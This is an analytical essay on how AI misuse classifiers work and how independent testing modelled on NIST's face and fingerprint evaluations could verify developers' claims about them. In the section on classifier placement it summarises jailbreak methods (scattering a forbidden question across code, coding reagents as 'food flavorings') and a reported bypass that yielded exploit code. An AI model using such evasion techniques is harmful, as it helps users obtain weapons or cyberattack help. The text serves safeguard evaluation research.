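# Lessons from biometric testing for the independent evaluation of AI safeguard classifiers

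## What safeguard classifiers and biometric matchers decide

A safeguard classifier is a model that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks suspected misuse. Developers of large language models run such classifiers alongside the main model, chiefly to keep people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. A biometric matcher is a program that compares two samples from human bodies, such as face photographs or fingerprints, and declares whether they came from the same person. Their purposes have little in common, but both systems reduce their input to a number, compare that number with a cut-off and act on the result, and both can make two kinds of error.

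Makers of face and fingerprint recognition once supplied most of the evidence about how well their own products worked. Over about three decades, outside testers took over much of that job, using data the makers had never seen and publishing the rates of both false matches and missed matches. For safeguard classifiers, most of the evidence still comes from the developers. Whether the biometric testers' methods would let a regulator trust a developer's claims depends on how similar the two kinds of system are, and the similarity is only partial.

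### Where a safeguard classifier sits

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and users find ways round the training. A jailbreak is an input built to get an AI system to give help that its safeguards should prevent. A classifier adds a barrier separate from the main model's trained refusals. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, treats the classifier as a function that takes in content and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the system replaces the model's answer with a stock refusal. A jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the classifier returns "allow" and the main model still produces something harmful.

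A refusal is only one possible response to a flag. Claude Fable is Anthropic's strongest public model. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system hands the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). These filters matter a good deal because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the current version. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards around it.

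A classifier can check the user's input before the main model starts, which saves the computation of generating an answer that should be blocked. It can also check the output while the model writes it. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), had one classifier for each job, and the input classifier served partly to catch attempts to get around the output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that beat the pair. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces, for instance across the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to write in coded language, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".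 A page about food flavorings easily passes an output classifier, but it looks much more suspicious next to the request that set up the code. Anthropic therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the input that led to it.

Even one exchange can be too small a unit to judge, since a user can spread a harmful project over many innocuous turns. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the whole conversation that Anthropic has run since June. After each answer, the system briefly instructs Claude to assess the conversation so far. Claude reports whether it involves a potentially harmful request, and gives the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. The check runs too late to block that answer, but it finds misuse for people to investigate.

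### A cheap screen and a stronger classifier

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage cascade, in which a lightweight screen scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Their January 2026 paper is probably the best guide to how Anthropic's filters work internally, because the company's later posts about Fable describe its classifiers only in outline.

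The cheap screen is a linear probe. While Claude processes text it computes large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it would normally use once and discard. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing next to running a second language model. The total is a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe produces a new score at every token (the word fragments in which language models process text), and the system averages over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trip it. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The system then combines the two scores:

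$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, a number that runs from strongly negative (harmless) to strongly positive (harmful). Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe gives an exchange +2 and the second classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35, or −0.25. If the cut-off for refusal were zero, the system would allow the exchange despite its high probe score. On Anthropic's test data, such a mixture did better than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make mistakes on different exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, also argues that attackers can craft text to fool a model's final output but will find its internal activations much harder to manipulate.

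A needless escalation uses some computing time but the user never notices it, so Anthropic can set a low threshold at the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges.

### Who chooses the threshold

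The score ranks exchanges from least to most suspicious. The system flags any exchange that scores at or above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A false positive is a harmless exchange that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful exchanges but block more harmless ones. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold by running the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and taking the value at which it refused one in a thousand. The company chooses that rate based on how much it is willing to annoy its users.

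Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A follow-up on cybersecurity lists what Anthropic intends to block, from ransomware down to the kind of exploit-writing that professional security testers do every day. Anthropic expects to allow much low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin.

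In biology Anthropic went further and launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every query. It relaxed the classifier in August 2026, and in its own tests the number of rerouted biology requests fell by about 85%. Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules that define forbidden content and retraining the classifier on them, which changes the scores it assigns. Raising the threshold would also have reduced the number, but without changing the scores. An outsider who sees only that fewer requests are blocked cannot tell whether the classifier has become better at separating forbidden requests from allowed ones or merely more lenient.

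The word "harmless" is also ambiguous. Fable still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and a scientist developing a drug would call each of those blocks a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 uses the term "false positives" only for blocked uses that the company does not intend the classifier to block, so the scientist's blocked requests are not errors under that definition.

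### How a matcher compares two samples

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how face recognition works. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition products. Software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. The matcher compares the vectors of two photographs and produces a similarity score, on a scale the vendor chooses. If the score reaches the threshold, the matcher reports a match. Fingerprint matchers traditionally start from the points where ridges end or fork, but they also produce a score and compare it with a threshold.

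A matcher should give a high score to two pictures of the same person and a low score to pictures of two different people. But some strangers look alike, and people age or are photographed in bad light, so the two sets of scores overlap and no threshold gets every pair right. A false positive occurs when the matcher matches two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two samples from the same person.

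Biometric matchers perform two tasks, verification and identification. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a new sample with a single stored one to decide whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks by recognizing its owner's face. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a sample with those of everyone in a database, without a claim of identity. It returns the most similar entries, or all those above a similarity threshold.

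Searching a database gives a matcher more chances to make an error. If a matcher confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, a search through a million strangers would turn up at least one false match about 63% of the time. Casinos run searches like this to spot gamblers they have banned, and governments run them to catch people applying for a visa under a second name. Some investigators use no threshold. The algorithm returns a fixed number of the nearest faces, say 50, and people review them. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% by construction and the reviewers' accuracy is what matters.

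### Why "positive" changes sides

Matchers and safeguard classifiers share the machinery of score and threshold. The errors, however, land on different people.

| | Face verification (unlocking a phone) | Face identification (searching a watchlist) | Safeguard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Similarity of two samples | Similarity to each person on the list | How likely an exchange is to be harmful |
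| At or above the threshold | Match: the person gets in | Match: officials look into the person | Flag: the system blocks, reroutes or reports the exchange |
| Who bears a false positive | The system's owner, because an impostor gets in | An innocent person, who may face accusation or detention | A legitimate user, who loses the help |
| Who bears a false negative | The rightful user, who usually has to try again | The system's owner and the public, because a wanted person passes | The public, because harmful help gets out |

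"Positive" means a match in biometrics and a flag in AI safeguards. In verification, a match grants access, whereas a flag blocks it. A false positive can therefore let a thief into a phone, but it makes a classifier block a harmless user, perhaps a chemistry teacher. The older term "false alarm" is also confusing. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) uses it for cases where a voice recognition system accepts an impostor, even though the system raises no alarm. A regulator who has learned from access-control reports to read a low false positive rate as a sign of security will misread a developer's document, where a low rate means that the classifier rarely blocks harmless use.

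Watchlist matching is the biometric task most similar to safeguard classification. Nearly everyone who passes a watchlist camera is innocent, as is nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot. In both cases, a false positive flags an innocent person and a false negative misses someone the system was meant to catch. But whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on the vendor's opinion. Grother and colleagues distinguish matchers from classification algorithms, which sort a single sample into categories that their makers defined beforehand. A safeguard classifier is a classification algorithm in this sense, because it applies a developer's written description of harm to a single exchange.

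A badly chosen threshold also harms different people in the two cases. A bank whose voice recognition accepts too many impostors loses money and customers. When a developer's classifier misses too much, most of the damage falls on people who never used the product, and such harm to outsiders is the usual reason for a regulator to take an interest.

### What a regulator can check

A regulator who does take an interest usually has little evidence beyond what the developer reports. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for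 everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine.

To interpret the 99% figure, a regulator would need the prompts that Anthropic tried, some idea of how much they varied, the classifier's threshold, and the number of harmless requests it blocked at that threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags benign coding and debugging requests more often, but does not say how much more often.

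Anthropic's broader claims have the same gaps. In a statement about access to the two models, the company wrote that thousands of hours of testing had shown Fable's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. It added that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Both claims may well be true, but "more effective" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attacks, and readers can't judge how much the testing shows without knowing who the attackers were and what tools they used.

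Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic redacted its published *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) partly because the full version contains information that attackers could use. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the work. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* notes that its team has no access to the monitoring systems of frontier companies. Speech researchers settled on a different rule long ago. Bonastre and colleagues say that performance claims should come from independent evaluators, not from the teams under evaluation.

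Two government bodies have examined the classifiers more closely. Anthropic reports that, under agreements with the company, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute each tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June change. Anthropic summarizes the outcome in one sentence, writing that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no error rate or threshold with it and does not describe the attacks that CAISI tried.

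## Who runs the test and who controls its results

CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5 themselves, but the public heard their verdict from Anthropic. Whether that counts as an independent test depends on whether one means who pays for it, who picks the data, who runs the system, or who decides whether to release the results. An evaluator can be independent of the developer in one of these respects and dependent on it in another. For example, a laboratory might choose its own attacks and run them honestly, but still need its client's permission to publish the results.

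In NIST's tests of face and fingerprint recognition, the developer now controls none of the four. The testers took more than a decade to reach this arrangement.

### From FERET to today's tests

In the 1990s the US Department of Defense paid for research on face recognition through a program called FERET (Face Recognition Technology). It held tests in 1994, 1995 and 1996 to measure the researchers' progress. *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 2000) describes a database of 14,126 images of 1,199 people, which the organisers divided into a part for developing algorithms and a part that they kept back.

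By 2000, companies were selling dozens of face recognition systems, and government agencies kept asking how well they worked. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology office set up the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) with two other agencies to find out. In *Evaluation Report*, Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001) complained that vendors and potential customers had been quoting outstanding performance figures that were "virtually useless" without details of the test behind them.

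The sponsors of the 2000 test chose the images and wrote the report, but the vendors ran their own systems. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Phillips and Bone, 2001) includes the entry form and rules in its appendices. Each vendor sent up to two technicians to a Navy site, where they received the test images on a CD-ROM. The vendor's system had to compare each of 13,872 images with all the others. Government staff supervised, took the CD back at the end and could inspect the computer's disks for leftover copies. These precautions were sensible, but a technician with access to both the system and the test images could, at least in principle, adjust the system to suit those images. By 2006 the government supplied the test environment as well as the images.

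NIST was a technical consultant in 2000 and later ran the tests itself. Since 2017 it has run them continuously, so developers can submit an algorithm when it is ready instead of waiting for the next round. By 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 algorithms to the verification track alone, according to *What is the FRVT?* in the trade publication Biometric Update. NIST divided the program in two in 2023, according to the same publication's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers verification and identification, while the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyzes other aspects of a picture, such as the person's age or whether two faces have been blended into one.

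The fingerprint tests developed in much the same way. The first large one, FpVTE, required vendors to supply both hardware and software in 2003. In the 2012 round they sent only software, and NIST ran it on its own servers. NIST's *Exemplar One-to-Many Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025) is the test plan for the successor, FRIF, which accepts submissions at any time. (Friction ridges are the ridges on fingers and palms.) A parallel series, MINEX, checks whether one company's matcher works with fingerprint data encoded by another company's software, and the US government uses the results when choosing software for identity cards.

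### What a developer signs

A developer must sign an agreement before NIST will test anything. The four-page *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) covers face identification. When NIST split the program, it left its participation procedures unchanged, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated). NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025) has nearly the same clauses as the face identification agreement.

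NIST does not allow anonymous entry. The developer acknowledges that NIST will publish the results under the organisation's name, and NIST does not accept applications from Gmail addresses.

A developer can withdraw until NIST receives its software, in which case NIST's reports will not show that it applied. After that, it can no longer withdraw. *IREX 10*, NIST's list of answers for entrants to its iris recognition test, says that NIST will not give developers a preview of their results or retract an algorithm. If a developer sends a better algorithm, NIST posts the new results and keeps the old ones. NIST's *MINEX III FAQs* also say that NIST will not take down a poor fingerprint result.

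Under the signed agreement, NIST will publish "all results obtained". The developer also agrees not to file any claim related to the test against NIST, its staff or its sponsors, which presumably covers a lawsuit to stop NIST from publishing a bad score. NIST can change the details of the test by posting new ones on its website, and these override the agreement.

The agreement has no clause about a fee because NIST doesn't charge one. NIST says so explicitly for other tests, including the one in its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a project partly funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Developers bear their own costs and agree not to ask for compensation. NIST therefore doesn't depend on developers' money and loses no revenue if one of them goes to a more lenient laboratory.

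Companies can accept these terms because NIST protects their trade secrets. A company sends NIST compiled software in encrypted form. NIST promises to guard the software as it would its own confidential information and not to give it to anyone else without written permission. It may use the software only for the agreed test and to rerun that test if errors turn up, though for fingerprints it has also reserved the right to use the software in other studies of forensic algorithms. Patrick Grother, who leads the face tests, told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that NIST does not require source code or training data. *NIST’s Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025), a talk, lists "black box" and "IP-protecting" among the features of the tests. Black-box testing helps protect intellectual property because a tester who never looks inside the software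 has few secrets to leak.

Finally, a developer may advertise its results only if it includes the test's web address and a statement that the results are not an endorsement by NIST. Vendors in 2000 had to print a similar notice. The notice probably stops few buyers from treating a high rank as an endorsement, but it means that NIST has not vouched for any product and so does not have to defend its reputation when one later fails.

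### Who tests safeguards, and who can stop publication

People test AI safeguards in 2026 under several arrangements, and none of them matches NIST's.

| Test | Who pays | Who picks the test cases | Whose computers run the system | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face and fingerprint tests | US government | NIST | NIST's | NIST; the developer only by not submitting |
| Developer's own test | Developer | Developer | Developer's | Developer |
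| Firm that the developer hires | Developer | Firm, within the agreed scope | Usually the developer's | Usually the developer, through the contract |
| UK AI Security Institute or CAISI | Government | The government body | Usually the developer's | Government; the developer's rights depend on the agreement |
| Nonprofit using the public interface | Donors | Nonprofit | Developer's | Nonprofit |

A developer that tests its own classifier can leave out a bad result without anyone outside knowing. An outside firm may be better at attacking the classifier and more candid about what it finds. But unless the firm's contract guarantees publication, the developer can withhold the report. The firm also has an incentive to please the developer, which decides whether to hire it again.

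The government bodies need the developer's cooperation, though not its money. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early essay from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. The institute wants a version of the model that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse requests. It also wants to switch the safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's own testers. It needs time as well, because even light, automated testing takes one to two weeks with reporting, and a full attempt by expert attackers can take several weeks.

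The institute also asks for guarantees that the company will not log its tests. NIST doesn't need this guarantee because it runs the vendor's software on its own machines. Tests of a frontier AI system normally run on the developer's servers, where the developer could record every attack and train its classifier to block those specific attacks. Running the system on the evaluator's computers would solve this, but the developer would also have to hand over the main model, or at least the parts whose activations the classifier reads. A leak of those would harm the developer far more than a leak of a compiled library would harm a face recognition vendor.

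In that essay, the institute did not commit to publishing every result or say who decides which to publish. It described reporting its findings to companies before launch and handling their information under government rules for commercially sensitive material. It was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security. The government can hold a result back, and whether the company can depends on what the two sides agreed. By contrast, NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, publishes every vendor's face recognition scores by name, even if the vendor objects.

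Nonprofits that test through the same interface as ordinary customers have the most freedom to publish. FAR.AI, for example, keeps a public leaderboard for safeguards. A developer can close a tester's account, but it has no contract that lets it suppress the findings. The nonprofit may choose to withhold the prompts that got past the safeguards, since they would help attackers. Face recognition testers hardly have this problem, because a published false match rate does not show anyone how to impersonate a stranger. Testers using the customer interface can find out whether a system as a whole gives harmful help, but they see too little to measure the classifier. A chat window shows a refusal without the classifier's score, and often without any sign of whether the classifier or the main model's training caused it.

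### Why independence should make a claim credible

The argument for independent testing has several premises, some more secure than others. The first, which nobody disputes, is that a developer gains from a good result. This is a reason to doubt the results a company publishes, but its private tests may be honest, because it also wants to know whether its filter works.

A tester makes many choices that affect the result and that readers can't easily check. Blackburn and colleagues made this point about face recognition, where the lighting and the age of the photographs matter a great deal. For a safeguard, the choice of attacks, the number of attempts and the threshold matter at least as much.

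The argument then requires a tester with no reason to make those choices in the developer's favour. Blackburn and colleagues' rule is that the testing organisation should gain nothing if one algorithm beats the others. Their own sponsors had an interest in the results, which they planned to use in deciding what to buy, but a buyer wants accurate results and doesn't care which vendor wins. This neutrality is harder to get when a government tests a single company's safeguards, because the tester has to be indifferent to whether that product passes. A government that uses the product, or wants its domestic AI industry to prosper, may not be indifferent.

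The last premise is that the results come out whatever they are, and it does more work than people tend to assume. Take an invented classifier that stops 90% of attacks, and a firm that tries 20 of them. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the classifier has about a 12% chance of stopping all 20. Now suppose that the developer hires five such firms and may choose which report to release. The chance that at least one of them found no successful attack is

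$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{20})^5 \approx 0.48$$

So the developer has nearly an even chance of being able to announce, truthfully, that an outside firm failed to break its safeguards. Every firm in the example was honest and chose its own attacks, but the announcement misleads readers because the developer controlled publication. This is why I think the withdrawal clause in NIST's agreement is at least as valuable as the one on money.

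Even when all these conditions are met, independence only removes a motive for getting the answer wrong. A neutral tester who knows only weak attacks will honestly report that a weak safeguard is strong. The AI Security Institute acknowledged this limit when it wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

### Developers who stay away

NIST's tests are voluntary, so a company can try its software privately and enter only if it expects to do well. In the identification results that NIST published in November 2018, 45 developers took part, but Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not, as IAPP reported. NIST also has long required high accuracy in verification before it lets a developer into the identification track, and in October 2026 it set an explicit minimum, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N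 face recognition evaluation*. The published scores are therefore probably better than the industry as a whole would achieve.

The results can still be accurate for each company that entered, which is what a regulator assessing a particular product needs. Grother told IAPP that vendors "generally have no idea how effective their algorithms are relative to somebody else's", so some confident vendors rank lower than they expected, and NIST publishes their results. Vendors that stay away can lose business once customers expect a score. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and sometimes an explicit requirement. No comparable expectation exists yet for safeguard classifiers, so a regulator can infer very little from a developer's absence from a test.

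Another worry is that government evaluators depend on companies for access to their models. A company that dislikes a report can offer less time or a more restricted version of the model next year, and evaluators may soften their reports to avoid this. The UK institute describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, a useful relationship but one that makes it awkward to publish findings that embarrass them. NIST depends on federal funding. During a lapse in that funding, which vendors had no part in, it posted a notice that most of its website would not be updated and that nobody would answer submitted forms.

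An evaluator needs only a customer's account to attack a safeguard from outside, so a company can't easily prevent a determined government from testing what it sells to everyone. Privileged access does help evaluators learn what the model could do without its safeguards. Evaluators and developers should also settle the terms before anyone knows the result. NIST gets the developer's signature on its terms before or together with the software. The UK institute already designs its experiments and drafts its reports before it receives a model, which makes it harder for a company to bargain over the method afterwards. The same kind of agreement could include a promise to publish, but the company would have to accept it and has no obvious reason to.

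A small face recognition vendor has a strong reason to agree to be tested. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in NIST's identification ranking in September 2026. An unknown company would struggle to buy such publicity, and NIST provides it free. Anthropic and OpenAI are already well known. Their customers mostly choose a model for what it can do, and many would regard a stricter filter as a nuisance. A high rank for safeguards would therefore win such a company little, while a low one would alarm regulators and show attackers which model to target. Some well-known companies were missing from the 2018 results, which fits this pattern.

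Microsoft is an exception. It entered and did well, and its president, Brad Smith, alluded to the score in a speech calling for a law that would make face recognition companies open their products to third-party tests. A large company can want a public test when it expects to pass and wants its rivals to have to take it too. But Smith asked for a legal requirement, which suggests he did not expect the others to volunteer.

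This objection seems largely correct, so developers are unlikely to build a NIST-style test of safeguards on their own initiative. Someone with power over sales would have to give them a reason to seek a good result. The US government showed that it has this power when it imposed export controls in June 2026. With its best models off the market, Anthropic had a strong reason to want a test that officials would believe.

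## What counts as a correct answer

Officials will believe a test only if they accept its ground truth, which is the answer it treats as correct for each item. A tester needs ground truth before counting errors. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, but whether a prompt is misuse depends on a policy, the context and who is asking. The most fundamental objection to the comparison with biometrics is therefore that misuse has no definitive answer, and that a safeguard's "false positive rate" only measures how often the tester and the developer disagree.

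### Mistakes in the face labels

Biometric testers get labels wrong too. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) announced that NIST had replaced the mugshots it had used for the previous two years with a set that had "much better identity label integrity". The measured rates of missed matches were substantially lower as a result. NIST also corrected some labels in a set of press-style photographs. Before these changes, some of the errors NIST attributed to vendors' algorithms were caused by its own labels.

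If someone files a photograph of one man under another man's name, a good matcher will give it a low score against the second man's real photograph, and the test will wrongly count a false negative. The best algorithm in that 2019 edition missed 0.41% of true mugshot pairs, so one wrong label in every 200 pairs would cause more apparent errors than the algorithm does.

The false positive rate is less sensitive to bad labels, because NIST compares mugshots of different people about a hundred million times and a few people filed under two names make little difference. A safeguard tester can't generate harmless examples by pairing up records, so someone has to judge whether each prompt is harmless.

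NIST could correct its labels because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. The same edition includes twenty pairs of photographs that researchers had chosen because they were difficult for leading algorithms. Twelve pairs show one person and eight show two different people, however hard it is to tell which.

### The same words from different people

A nurse might ask a chatbot how much paracetamol would kill an adult because she wants to know when a patient needs urgent treatment, but a person planning suicide could type the same question. The chatbot might give a rough figure, warn that the lethal dose varies between patients and recommend calling a poison centre.

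Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) compared several safety filters in *CourtGuard* and printed the rules they gave to two of them. Under the rules for Meta's Llama Guard 4, models should not provide professional medical advice. The rules for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard were based on a standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They allow health advice with a clear disclaimer and require the filter to assume good intent in ambiguous cases. The reply to the nurse arguably breaks the Llama Guard rule and satisfies the MLCommons one. A classifier for biological weapons should not flag it.

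A system administrator might ask for a script to list the open ports on a server, meaning the channels on which it accepts connections. This is routine maintenance on her own company's machine and possibly the first step of a break-in on someone else's. Who owns the server is a matter of fact, but the prompt doesn't include it. A tester can invent a backstory, but the classifier receives only the prompt, so it has to treat the administrator and an intruder the same way. The label is therefore a decision about how to treat everyone who might send that prompt, which has no equivalent in face recognition.

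A history student's question about how nerve agents affect the body is easier to judge. Nearly any expert would call it harmless, and the MLCommons-based rules allow explanations that leave out quantities and steps. But Fable reroutes toxicology requests on purpose, so the dispute is over whether intentional rerouting counts as an error.

Sometimes the missing context is in a picture. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, give the example of someone asking for the best camera settings for moving trains, which is harmless unless the picture shows that they are standing on the track rather than above the rail yard. They audited six tests of this kind, and in one of them the unsafe pictures tended to be larger. A rule that classified a picture as unsafe if either side was longer than 640 pixels got 82.3% of the answers right, and matched or beat six of seven commercial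 models. A good score on that test would therefore not show that a model had detected the danger, even if every label were correct.

A tester also has to decide how much of the exchange to label. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), labels for the prompt alone agreed with labels for the prompt and response together in only 57% to 63% of 1,050 cases. Most of the disagreements involved malicious prompts that received safe responses. An input classifier is right to flag such a prompt, but an exchange classifier may also be right to allow the exchange, so the tester needs a separate set of labels for each.

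### How often labellers disagree

Raw agreement can make labellers look more consistent than they are. If two people each marked a random 10% of items as harmful, they would agree on 82% of the items by chance. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety filters. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of prompts, and the new annotators' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.55. The researchers had picked prompts about which their own classifiers were unsure, so the 28% mismatch is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, and the disagreements were concentrated among those, which are the inputs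 a safeguard most needs to classify correctly.

Suleymanov and colleagues audited several datasets and reversed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. They reversed a label only when three human auditors agreed unanimously, so the individual corrections are fairly credible. The selection of items is less credible, because the auditors concentrated on those that the team's own filter, CourtGuard, had flagged as violations contrary to their existing labels. If a rival filter had correctly flagged an item that CourtGuard passed, the item probably kept its wrong label.

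The corrections changed the scores a lot, even though the filters stayed the same. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 4's accuracy rose from 50% to 63%. CourtGuard's best version rose from 75% to 89%, matching WildGuard, a competing filter that had scored five points higher before the corrections.

An audit can also find the opposite error. In *Protect* (2025), a "teacher" model relabeled the training data of a filter for businesses and changed about 21% of the labels, mostly by clearing items wrongly labeled "failed". But a model's labels may also be unreliable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the kappas between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The judges showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many samples, so imperfect labels may be good enough to rank filters even where they are too poor to measure an error rate.

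Raters sometimes disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters marked a polite reply as unsafe because the user had been offensive, although their task was to judge only the reply. Better instructions should fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The policy was unclear on whether that was acceptable, so its writers would have to decide. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group called this unsafe, while raters with less schooling called it safe. It is hard to see what fact would settle this. A majority vote would produce a label but hide the disagreement.

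More encouragingly, people can apparently agree that something is unsafe even when they disagree about why. Five reviewers checked every item in *ATBench* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents at work, and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five items. They made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk. However, the reviewers belonged to the team that built the dataset, and they were checking existing labels, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch.

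### What one wrong label in a hundred does

Even a small share of wrong labels can ruin a measured false positive rate. Take a filter with these invented figures: it flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and catches 95% of harmful ones. The tester runs it on 10,000 supposedly harmless prompts, of which 1% are really harmful. The measured false positive rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.01049$$

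or about 1.05%, ten times the true rate. Of the roughly 105 prompts that the filter flags, 95 are harmful prompts that it was right to flag. The test counts them all as errors.

Suppose a second filter also flags 0.1% of harmless prompts but catches only half of the harmful ones. Its measured false positive rate would be about 0.6%. A regulator who looked only at this figure would prefer the second filter, even though its rate is lower only because it misses more harmful prompts.

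The same contamination distorts the false negative rate far less. If 1% of the supposedly harmful prompts were really harmless, the first filter's measured false negative rate would rise from 5% to about 5.9%. Label errors matter most when the true error rate is tiny, as with a threshold like Anthropic's one refusal in a thousand. To keep the measured rate within 10% of the true rate in this example, the tester could allow only about one harmful prompt per 10,000 labeled harmless. The audits above found problems at hundreds of times that rate, though in datasets or samples with many difficult items.

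The tester doesn't need to relabel every prompt. Reviewers can re-examine the 105 flagged prompts, mixed with some unflagged ones so that they don't know which ones the filter flagged. Removing the 95 harmful prompts leaves 10 false positives among 9,905 items, or 0.1%. The tester must repeat this for every filter, because corrections based on one filter's flags would favour that filter, as may have happened in CourtGuard's audit. The reviewers also need a definition of misuse to decide which prompts are harmful.

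### Three possible answer keys

One remedy is to score only the items on which experts agree. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as mental health counsellors, used a version of this to check its automated judge. It excluded items on which an expert gave a neutral verdict, and its consensus set had 86 items. This makes the answer key defensible but the test easier. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests for harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about 143 of 525 responses. A further rater judged 40% of the disputed responses harmful, whereas 17.5% of the agreed ones were. Dropping the disputed items would have removed nearly half of the harmful responses. For safeguards the loss could be worse, since Ferrao and colleagues found disagreement concentrated among adversarial prompts. A filter could score well on the agreed items and still fail on disguised requests.

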